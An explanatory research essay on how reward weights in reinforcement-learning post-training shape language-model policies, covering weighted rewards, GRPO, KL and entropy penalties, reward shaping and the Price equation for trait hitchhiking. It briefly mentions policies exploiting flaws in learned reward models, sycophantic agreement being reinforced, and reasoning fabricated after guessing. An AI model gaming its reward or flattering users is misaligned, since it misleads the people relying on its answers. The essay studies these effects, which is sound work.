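# How strongly a trained policy's internal reasoning depends on the weights in its reward

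## Reward weights, and what it means for a policy to reason differently

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. The score is called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system step by step to increase it. Developers usually have more than one goal. For example, they may want a chat model to answer correctly, refuse dangerous requests and keep its answers short. To combine these goals into one reward, they score each goal, multiply each score by a number called a reward weight or coefficient, and add the results. The weights determine how much each goal counts when goals conflict, and developers often choose them by trying a few values and keeping one that works.

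A policy trained with slightly different reward weights would presumably behave slightly differently, but its internal reasoning may or may not differ too. Two policies can give the same answers while relying on different parts of the input, and the difference may appear only in situations absent from their training. A developer who finds that changing a reward weight barely changes the outputs therefore still does not know whether the reasoning behind them has changed.

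### Learning from rewards

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat learning to keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random, but after many rounds of trial and error it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. The rule it learns is its policy, a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation.

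For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. The policy starts from a model that has already learned a great deal from text, whereas the thermostat started from nothing. No formula scores helpfulness, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, they train a model to follow instructions. Second, they collect comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers, and they train another network, the reward model, to give answers numerical scores that predict those choices. Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

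In mathematics and programming, a program can check the result. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking program. A correct answer earns a fixed reward and any other answer earns 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, recommends such rewards wherever the task allows them, because the program returns the same score every time, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that a policy can exploit. Verifiable rewards still leave weights to choose, because, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, being able to check an answer does not settle what else to reward, or by how much.

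### The reward as a weighted sum

Written out, the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, r_k(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer that the policy $\pi$ writes, $r_k$ is the score on one reward component, such as correctness or brevity, and $w_k$ is the weight of that component. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. The last term is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it becomes large when the policy favours answers that were improbable under the starting model. The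 coefficient $\beta$ is one more weight to choose. Many recent developers set it to zero, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that several recipes with rule-based rewards have dropped the penalty.

*Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, gives all the reward weights. An answer in the required format earns 0.1, and a correct one earns a further 0.9. The model gets another 0.1 if the problem, reasoning and answer are all in the same language. A length penalty grows from 0 to −0.1 as the answer approaches the maximum length. A correct answer in the user's language therefore earns 1.1, or 1.0 if it runs past the limit, and a wrong answer in the right format and language earns 0.2. Mistral removed the KL penalty, on the grounds that the policy drifted far from its starting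 point anyway and that keeping a copy of the old model used computing power. The language reward, a ninth of the reward for correctness, is reasonable but not mathematically determined, and 0.05 or 0.2 would have been reasonable too.

Only the ratios among the weights $w_k$ and $\beta$ matter in the formula, so doubling all of them leaves the best policy unchanged. In practice, the training algorithm can distort these ratios. A common one, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. In the version that *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each answer's weighted sum and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all four answers in a group are correct and two of them lose 0.01 for length, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99, which become +1, +1, −1 and −1 after this step. A penalty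 ten times as large yields the same four numbers. So on prompts that the policy has mastered, a tiny penalty affects training as strongly as a large one.

Penalties can account for much of what training achieves. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes an agent for office-type work whose task score rose from 69.3% to 80.3% during training. The score that the algorithm optimised, which subtracts penalties, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%. About half of that gain therefore came from avoiding penalties rather than solving more tasks.

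### Weights that nobody writes down

The mix of comparisons used to train a reward model also acts as a set of weights. Suppose a developer has two collections of comparisons, both with prompts in which a user states a doubtful belief. Raters preferred a supportive answer to an accurate one 80% of the time in the "warm" collection, but only 20% of the time in the "strict" collection. The usual reward model assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. If nothing in its input distinguishes the two collections, it fits a score gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ between the supportive and accurate answers, where $q$ is the share of all raters who chose the supportive answer.

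With equal parts of each collection, $q$ is 0.5 and the gap is zero. With 60% warm data, $q$ is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and the supportive answer scores 0.24 higher. With 40% warm data, the accurate answer scores 0.24 higher. The mixture implicitly sets a weight on agreeableness, and a shift of ten percentage points from an equal split determines whether that weight is positive or negative. Lambert warns that preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive or confident, relative to being accurate, can reinforce a model's habit of agreeing with its users.

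### Where the numbers come from

A developer needs weights because the components of a reward come in different units. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, try to write a reward for a self-driving car and find that even a single component, obeying the law, mixes units, since the penalties for breaking it include fines, hours lost to the courts and time in prison. They suggest converting everything to money. Some prices exist, such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020, but a passenger's fright at late braking is harder to price. They also asked other researchers about their reward design and received accounts of eight publications. All eight teams had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or components by hand until the car drove acceptably.

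Language-model developers work in much the same way. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) trains a model to answer questions in various languages from English evidence. Its "practical heuristic" is to start with three equal weights, then halve the one for using the right language so that it does not dominate early training. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), on recognising emotions, sets six weights between 0.5 and 4.0 by a coarse grid search. Both papers first confine every reward component to the range from 0 to 1. *PoEM* (2026) rescales each of its 20 rule-based rewards by that reward's mean and standard deviation over 36,000 responses. This makes the numbers comparable, but it does not determine how many standard deviations of formality should count as much as one of sentence length. The same paper tries three mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness: 50/50, 75/25 and 25/75.

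The best evidence on how trial and error affects reward design comes from Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their latest reward. They also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent's task was to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Participants set the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. In 53% of cases, the submitted numbers failed to encode the task, so even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing in some layouts. A typical mistake was to rank the four states by how good they seemed and forget that rewards accumulate. One participant gave a small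 positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, which made the best policy to stand at the water and drink forever.

Booth and colleagues also ran 5,196 such rewards through the same learning algorithm, training ten agents on each, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). The experiment used one toy world and measured only behaviour, but it suggests that hand-tuned weights partly reflect the algorithm in use when the designer stopped tuning, and not only what the designer values.

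A larger weight on one part of the reward does not reliably raise the score for that part. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave syntax 60% of the reward for a model that writes formal descriptions of workflows. The syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under a reward without that emphasis.

### Four things that can change

"The policy changed" can mean at least four things. The easiest to measure is a change in its outputs on the kind of task it trained on. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) retrained a model that writes case reports on rare diseases, starting from one checkpoint and using several sets of reward weights, with the same data, training budget and evaluation. The default weights scored 71.68 on average, and a version with no reward for finding the right source article scored 69.83. The comparison is well controlled, but it covers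 only output scores, and the figures don't include a spread across repeated training runs. For comparison, Lambert cites Olmo 3 measurements in which rerunning a test on the same model gave standard deviations of 0.16 to 1.48 points, depending on the test.

Outputs can change on new tasks while staying the same on old ones. In Booth and colleagues' grid world, 83% of the participants' rewards encoded the task correctly when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only the first layout would have missed failures that appeared only in the second.

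Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a reward can shape that text. In Mistral's early runs, the text often mixed English, Chinese and Russian. The 0.1 bonus for a consistent language, together with some translated problems, nearly eliminated this mixing, and performance on reasoning tasks held up. The underlying computation may or may not have changed too, since written reasoning is only partial evidence of how a model reaches its answer.

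That computation is the policy's internal reasoning: which inputs and internal features it uses, and how it combines them. Feature reliance is the part of it that researchers can most readily measure, namely how much a policy's choice depends on a given input or feature. It can differ where outputs agree. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network to predict the reward in a maze where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block. The true rule checks whether the agent now covers the block. The network had learned a different rule: output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere, and 1 if none is. In the training maze the two agree, because the agent hides the block when it stands on it. When the researchers deleted the block altogether, the network still returned a reward of about 1. (This was a network that predicts rewards, not a policy,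 and the study did not vary any weight. Policies can diverge in the same way.)

The thermostat can also illustrate the reverse. Suppose its designer adds a small penalty for burning fuel. The old policy turned the heater on below 70°F, and the new one turns it on below 69°F, so they do opposite things at 69.5°F. Yet both depend only on the temperature, and they use it in the same way apart from the threshold. If the new thermostat had instead come to depend on the time of day, because the room cools every evening, its reliance would have changed, but there might be no visible difference in its behavior until a cold afternoon.

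### Tools for looking inside

A saliency map shows which parts of an input most influenced a network's output. Michaud and colleagues made some maps by computing how fast the output changes with each pixel, and others by blurring one region at a time and recording the effect. Such maps are better at suggesting hypotheses than at proving them, so the researchers tested their hypotheses with hand-made inputs like the maze without a goal.

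A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a network's internal activity. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks internal activity down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and many features match a concept that people can name. In a causal intervention, a researcher changes the internal activity, for instance by deleting or amplifying one feature, and observes whether the output changes. Interventions give the most direct evidence among these tools that the policy relies on the activity that was changed.

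All of them need a comparison with the network before training. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, plotted the internal activity of robot-arm policies and found that situations with similar rewards lay close together. They found much the same structure in a policy with random weights, which received its input from a separately trained image compressor, so the reward had not produced that structure.

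### Comparing a weight with a seed

An experiment to answer the question would train policies at two values of one reward weight, with the same starting model, data and training budget, and measure feature reliance in every policy on the same inputs. It would repeat this with several random seeds, which fix the chance events in training, such as the order of the data and which answers the model samples. (In a small agent the seed usually sets the initial network as well.) Several seeds are needed because two runs with identical rewards also differ. Lambert writes that the seed can have meaningful effects on the final model, and advises developers to run several on their best settings. The difference between runs that share a reward is the seed baseline, and the effect of a weight means little until it is divided by that baseline.

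The numbers in this calculation are invented. The weight is on a length penalty, and the measure is how much the policy's probability of agreeing with a user falls when a researcher deletes its internal feature for "the user's own opinion".

| Length penalty | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The average difference between a run at 0.10 and a run at 0.15 is 0.08, while the average difference between runs that share a penalty is 0.033. The ratio is 2.4, and it would be about 1 if the weight had no effect. If the runs had instead come out at 0.10, 0.34 and 0.22 under the smaller penalty and at 0.18, 0.42 and 0.30 under the larger, the means would be the same, but the average difference would be 0.13 between penalties and 0.16 within them, a ratio of 0.8. In that case, someone who trained only one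 policy at each penalty could have reported a rise of 0.32 or a fall of 0.16, depending on luck.

Three seeds at each value are too few even in the favourable case. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and the groups separate completely in 2 of them, so chance alone would produce complete separation 10% of the time. With four runs at each value, this falls to 2 in 70, or about 3%. The researcher also has to name the feature in advance, because among thousands of SAE features some will show a large ratio by chance. It helps to report each policy's KL divergence from the starting model, because a larger penalty may only have moved the policy further in the same direction, which is a different finding from changing its direction.

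Each of the studies above does part of this. Booth et al. varied the reward and repeated the training, but scored only behaviour. *MedCaseAgent* varied the weights and compared output scores. Michaud et al. and McInroe et al. looked inside their networks, but did not vary a reward weight.

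## Theory of the optimal policy: when a small change of weight changes it

A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher average reward. The simplest version of the question is how the optimal policy changes when a developer slightly changes a reward weight, regardless of seeds or whether training would ever find that policy. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) analyzes this for language models and finds that the value of each action changes smoothly with the reward, but the best action can change abruptly.

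### Action values move smoothly

Xu treats writing an answer as a series of actions, each of which adds one token (a word or part of a word). The text so far is the state $s$, the next token is the action $a$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for adding it. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward a policy collects if it takes $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards, where a reward $t$ steps later counts $\gamma^t$ times as much. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

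$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1.

Suppose the reward changes by at most $\delta$ everywhere, and let $D$ be the largest resulting change in any action value. The first term on the right changes by at most $\delta$. The second changes by at most $\gamma D$, because the maximum of several numbers cannot move further than the number that moves most. So $D \le \delta + \gamma D$, which rearranges to

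$$D \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a change of 0.01 in the reward moves the values by at most 0.1, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ by at most 1. The worst case is a change with the same sign at every step. When the reward arrives only once, at the end of the answer, as it often does for language models, no value moves by more than the change in that reward.

A change of weight fits this description. If the reward is $w r_1 + (1-w) r_2$ and both scores lie between 0 and 1, moving $w$ by 0.02 changes the reward by at most 0.02. (When Xu comes to policies with several rewards, the analysis holds the weights fixed and changes the component scores instead. But the results for a single reward apply to the weighted sum directly.)

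### The best action can jump

An optimal policy puts all its probability on the actions with the highest value, however narrow their lead. Xu proves that if every state has a single best action under the current reward and all rewards close to it, then the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward. With a finite vocabulary, this means that a small enough change in the reward leaves the policy unchanged. By the bound above, a change in the reward can reduce the best action's lead $g$ by at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so the action stays best as long as $\delta < g(1-\gamma)/2$.

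If two actions tie, the margin is zero, and Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change of reward can make either one the unique optimum. Xu raises the value of one tied action by $\varepsilon$, leaves the other tied actions unchanged, and solves the Bellman equation for the reward that would produce these values. That reward differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma)$, which goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, but the raised action is the unique optimum for every positive $\varepsilon$. A policy that always chose another tied action must then switch completely. One that split its probability evenly among $m$ tied actions must still move $(m-1)/m$ of it, which is at least half.

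For example, suppose a policy has two possible answers to a prompt. Answer A scores 0.6 on warmth and 0.7 on brevity, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.8. Warmth has weight $w$ and brevity has weight $1-w$, so the rewards are

$$R_A = 0.6w + 0.7(1-w) = 0.7 - 0.1w, \qquad R_B = 0.5w + 0.8(1-w) = 0.8 - 0.3w$$

Both answers earn 0.65 at $w = 0.5$. B earns more below that weight and A earns more above it, so an optimal policy switches from always writing B at $w = 0.49$ to always writing A at $w = 0.51$. A policy that kept writing B at $w = 0.51$ would earn only 0.002 less than the optimal policy, so a developer watching the reward curve would probably not notice which answer the policy was writing.

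Xu's theorem guarantees only that *some* tiny change of reward breaks a tie. Changing the weight alters the reward in one particular way, which breaks the tie only if the tied answers have different component scores. If A and B were equally warm and equally brief, no value of $w$ would give them different rewards.

The effect of a small change in $w$ on average behaviour also depends on how the switching points are spread across prompts. Each answer's reward is a straight line in $w$, so with finitely many answers the best one changes at only a few values of $w$. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have one switching point, and these are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Moving $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 then completely reverses the policy on about 20 prompts, but shifts average behaviour by only about 2%. A benchmark average would change sharply only if many prompts switched at nearly the same weight.

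In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) acknowledge that a small change of reward can abruptly change the optimal policy, but write that the relationship "tends to be piece-wise continuous with sparse discontinuities". Their method gives an agent a description of the current reward as an extra input, and it relies on similar rewards usually having similar optimal policies. They offer the remark as motivation and did not count the discontinuities, so it is only mild evidence that such abrupt changes are rare.

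### Right-or-wrong rewards and ties

The switching points do bunch together in one common case, when a checking program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every correct answer then gets the same reward, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many policies share the maximum. A policy that always writes the same correct answer earns as much as one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers.

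Policies can also tie for optimal when they differ only in their written reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) treats the reasoning text and the final answer as separate parts of the output and rewards only the answer. Any distribution over reasoning texts is then optimal, as long as the right answer always follows. The text could mix languages, or be a justification that the model made up after guessing the answer, which Xu calls spurious reasoning.

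Suppose the reward also includes a length penalty of $c$ per 1,000 tokens, and a prompt has one correct answer of 500 tokens and another of 2,000. At $c = 0$ the two answers tie. For any $c$ between 0 and 2 the short one is the best choice, and at $c = 2$ an empty wrong answer, which earns 0, ties with it. So raising the penalty from 0 to 0.001 changes the optimal policy on every prompt of this kind, while raising it from 0.001 to 1 has no further effect on that policy. Xu calls such a small added reward a tie-breaker and says it can be useful. For example, a small bonus for the requested format makes the well-formatted answer the single best one among equally correct answers.

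If longer reasoning improves accuracy, the optimal length depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the model is right 92% of the time after 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 90% of the time after 500. With a penalty of $c$ per 1,000 tokens, the long version earns $0.92 - 2c$ and the short one $0.90 - 0.5c$, so they tie at $c \approx 0.013$. A developer who picks 0.02 rather than 0.01 therefore switches the optimal policy from long reasoning to short, probably without knowing it.

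### Entropy and KL penalties remove the jump

Developers can avoid exact jumps by rewarding the policy for keeping some randomness. The entropy of a policy in a state, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, is zero if the policy always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally probable. Xu adds $\alpha H$ to the reward at each step, with $\alpha > 0$. The optimal policy then gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ now includes future entropy bonuses, and two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ lead to policies that satisfy

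$$d_{TV}(\pi_1, \pi_2) \le \frac{1}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}\,\lVert R_1 - R_2\rVert_\infty$$

The left side is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other in a given state. The right side contains the largest difference between the two rewards. The proof first shows that the new action values satisfy the same $1/(1-\gamma)$ bound as before, then that converting values into probabilities multiplies a change by at most $1/(2\alpha)$.

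The drawback is that the policy keeps choosing answers it could improve on. Suppose there are 100,000 possible answers, of which one earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the optimal policy picks the right answer 99.98% of the time, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ it does so only 18% of the time, because there are so many wrong answers. Xu describes this effect as blurring the output. Such a policy also gives some probability to subtly false statements if the reward does not penalise them enough.

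A KL penalty has a similar effect, but it pulls the policy towards the starting model instead of towards uniform randomness. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimal policy in a few lines. Write the objective for one prompt as a sum over answers, require the probabilities to add up to 1, and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero. This gives $\log\pi(y) = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + R(y)/\beta + \text{constant}$, or

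$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes that the problem is strictly concave for any $\beta > 0$, so there is only one optimal policy. Answers with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. In Dymetman's toy example, five answers have starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy's probabilities for the correct answers approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which are their starting probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

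### Continuous but steep

The formula can be applied to answers A and B. If they start out equally probable, the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-(0.2w-0.1)/\beta})$.

| Weight on warmth | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability of A, β = 0.05 | Probability of A, β = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 40% | about 0% |
| 0.49 | 0.651 | 0.653 | 49% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 50% | 50% |
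| 0.51 | 0.649 | 0.647 | 51% | 98% |
| 0.60 | 0.640 | 0.620 | 60% | about 100% |

Both policies are continuous in $w$, but at the smaller $\beta$ the policy changes almost as abruptly between $w = 0.49$ and $w = 0.51$ as it would with no penalty. Xu's bound applies here with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$, because the two answers start out equally probable, and with $\gamma = 0$, because there is only one step. The reward of B changes most, by 0.006, so at $\beta = 0.05$ the probability of A can move by at most 6 percentage points, and it actually moves by 2. At $\beta = 0.0005$ the bound is 600 percentage points, so it doesn't restrict the change at all. Xu's training runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001, and at that value the same change in $w$ would raise the probability of A from 12% to 88%. The comparison is rough, because training software differs in how it averages the penalty over tokens.

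*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training with a noisy checking program. Without a KL penalty, the share of probability on bad answers goes to 0 or 1, depending on which side of a threshold the training falls. With any positive $\beta$, the share instead settles strictly between 0 and 1, but it can settle arbitrarily close to 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

Unequal starting probabilities move the switching point. If the starting model made A 100 times less probable than B, then at $\beta = 0.05$ A would remain less probable than B at every weight between 0 and 1, reaching only 7% with all the weight on warmth. At $\beta = 0.0005$ the switch would still happen, but at $w \approx 0.512$ instead of 0.5. So the same change in weight can have a large effect with one starting model and almost none with another.

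The continuity result also assumes that the policy can be any assignment of probabilities, but a real network can represent only some of them. Dymetman's toy example includes two imperfect policies. The first is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in nearly their original proportions. The second is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Their KL divergences from the starting model are 0.44 and 1.22, so they score $0.93 - 0.44\beta$ and $0.98 - 1.22\beta$, which are equal at $\beta \approx 0.064$. If a network could produce only these two policies, the better one would switch abruptly at that value despite the KL penalty. Real networks have far more than two options, but Dymetman argues that the same mechanism pushes them towards a handful of correct answers as developers lower $\beta$.

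### Changes of reward that change nothing

Some changes to a reward leave the optimal policy alone, whatever their size. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the most useful kind, potential-based shaping. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds the following reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

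$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the discounted sum of these rewards, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero at the end, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total shifts by this same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose a robot has to reach a door, the potential is minus its distance from the door in metres, and $\gamma = 1$. The robot earns 1 for each metre it moves towards the door and loses 1 for each metre it moves away, so walking in a circle earns nothing overall. Added rewards that are not potential-based can make circling worthwhile. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a bicycle-riding agent with a reward for reaching a destination and an extra one for staying balanced. The balancing rewards can add up to more than the reward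 for arriving, and if turning towards the destination is risky, the best policy may be to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures like this to rewards that were not potential-based. They also proved a converse result. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change other than adding a potential-based reward or multiplying the reward by a positive constant can make the optimal policy worse at the original task.

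Multiplying $F$ by a weight only rescales its potential, so the result is still a potential-based reward and the weight has no effect on the optimal policy. The weight can still affect learning, but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, for a humanoid robot, potential-based terms were much less sensitive to rescaling than ordinary ones. The potential-based terms hardly sped up learning, however, and the study compared behaviour, not internal features. Scores for the warmth or length of a finished answer are not potential-based, because they change which answer ranks highest.

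Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the general question of which rewards are interchangeable. Their interest is in inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour, which is possible only up to such equivalences. They group rewards into classes according to what the rewards have in common:

| What two rewards share | How the rewards may differ |
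|---|---|
| The order of all policies, from best to worst | Potential-based shaping, redistribution, multiplication by a positive constant |
| The optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| The optimal policy with an entropy bonus of fixed size | Potential-based shaping and redistribution only |

Redistribution means moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average reward the same. For example, an action that always gives a reward of 1 could instead give 0 or 2 on the toss of a coin.

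For answers A and B, the weights 0.6 and 0.9 are equivalent by the second criterion, because A is the optimal answer under both. This no longer holds once there is a penalty. With equal starting probabilities and $\beta = 0.05$, A has a probability of 60% at weight 0.6 and 83% at weight 0.9.

Multiplication by a constant is missing from the last row because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\alpha$. Skalse and Abate show that any rule that assigns policies to rewards continuously must depend on the reward's overall scale, unless it gives every reward the same policy. Suppose a continuous rule ignores scale. Take any two rewards and multiply both by smaller and smaller constants. Both approach a reward of zero everywhere, so by continuity their policies approach the same policy. But rescaling never changed either policy, so the two must have been identical from the start.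 Anyone who wants a policy to change smoothly with its reward weights therefore has to choose the weights' overall scale relative to the penalty.

These equivalences hold for one environment and one discount factor. If the probabilities of moving between states change at all, rewards that produced identical policies before can rank policies in opposite orders. The same can happen when the discount factor changes, if actions affect what happens next. This may partly explain why Booth and colleagues' ranking of grid-world rewards no longer held when they lowered the discount factor.

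### Behaviour and internal features

All of these theorems treat a policy as a table of probabilities and don't describe how a network computes that table, so they have no direct consequences for internal reasoning. Either the policy or the reasoning can change without the other.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that two learners can behave identically with different internals. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with each state's potential added to its value estimates. He proves that the two make the same updates throughout learning and, for a broad class of policies, behave indistinguishably, even though their stored values always differ by the potential. Such differences can arise in many more ways in networks, particularly because training covers only some of the states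 that the theorems assume.

A policy's behaviour can also change abruptly while its reasoning stays nearly the same, so an abrupt change in behaviour is not evidence of a change in reasoning. If a network multiplies each answer's warmth by $w$ and its brevity by $1-w$, then picks the answer with the higher total, its choice between A and B reverses between $w = 0.49$ and $w = 0.51$, although it still uses the same two features and the multiplier on warmth has grown by only 4%.

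The proofs involve no trained networks. Xu adds some training experiments, but they compare only outputs, and the paper lists the lack of systematic empirical tests as a limitation. Xu points out that real training is noisy, because each update uses a small random sample of data, and that this noise can push a policy from one nearly tied option to another. Near a tie, two runs with the same weight but different seeds may therefore differ as much as two runs with different weights. The seed baseline would then be largest where a small change of weight matters most. The theorems also do not determine which of the tied policies training will reach.

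## Theory of training: how a reward selects features it does not mention

Many policies tie for the best score under a reward that checks only whether answers are right. Which of them training reaches depends partly on what else the correct answers have in common during training. If answers that repeat a user's suggestion are usually right, rewarding correctness also makes the policy repeat suggestions more often, although no reward component scores whether an answer repeats a suggestion. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this trait hitchhiking in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They compare it to an experiment by Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist who began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959 and within a few generations had foxes with spotted coats and floppy ears.

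### The Price equation

The trait can be any measurable property of an answer, or of the network's internal activity while it processes that answer. Let $s_t(x,y)$ be the trait's score for prompt $x$ and answer $y$ after $t$ training steps, and let $p_t(x,y)$ be the probability of that pair. The trait level $T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[s_t]$ is the average score over pairs drawn with these probabilities. A training step multiplies the probability of each pair by

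$$\omega_t(x,y) = \frac{p_{t+1}(x,y)}{p_t(x,y)}$$

so an answer with $\omega = 1.2$ has become 20% more probable. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the average of $\omega$ under the old policy is 1, provided that the step gives no probability to pairs that had none.

An average under the new policy equals an average under the old one in which each pair counts $\omega$ times. The new trait level is therefore

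$$T_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s_{t+1}] = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s_t] + \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t (s_{t+1}-s_t)]$$

Now subtract $T_t$ from both sides. Because $\omega$ averages 1, $\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s_t] - T_t$ is the same as $\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s_t] - \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t]\,\mathbb{E}_t[s_t]$, which is the definition of a covariance. This gives

$$\Delta T_t = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s_t)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

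George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

The selection term is positive if the step made high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The transmission term measures how much the scores of answers change when their text stays the same. It is zero for a property of the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It may be nonzero for internal activity, because training can change how the network processes a given text.

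For example, suppose two answers are equally probable, and an internal feature has an activation of 1 on the first and 3 on the second. A training step changes their probabilities to 40% and 60%, which raises the average activation from 2 to 2.2. This increase of 0.2 is selection. The step also changes the network, so the same two answers now produce activations of 1.1 and 3.3. This raises the average to 2.42, and the additional 0.22 is transmission.

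Transmission bears more directly on internal reasoning, because it concerns how the network processes the same text. It is also harder to measure, since the direction that represents a concept can rotate during training. A measurement along a fixed direction then falls even if the concept is as active as before.

### What a weight does to the covariance

The reward does not appear in the Price equation, because it acts only through $\omega$. To see what a reward weight does, take an idealised update that multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(\eta R)$, where $R$ is the weighted sum of reward components and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a small step, $\omega$ is about $1 + \eta(R - \bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the average reward, so the selection term becomes

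$$\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, s) = \eta \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, s)$$

Each reward component raises or lowers the trait in proportion to its weight times its covariance with the trait. So in a single step, a small change in weight has a small, smooth effect, and a component uncorrelated with the trait has no direct effect at any weight.

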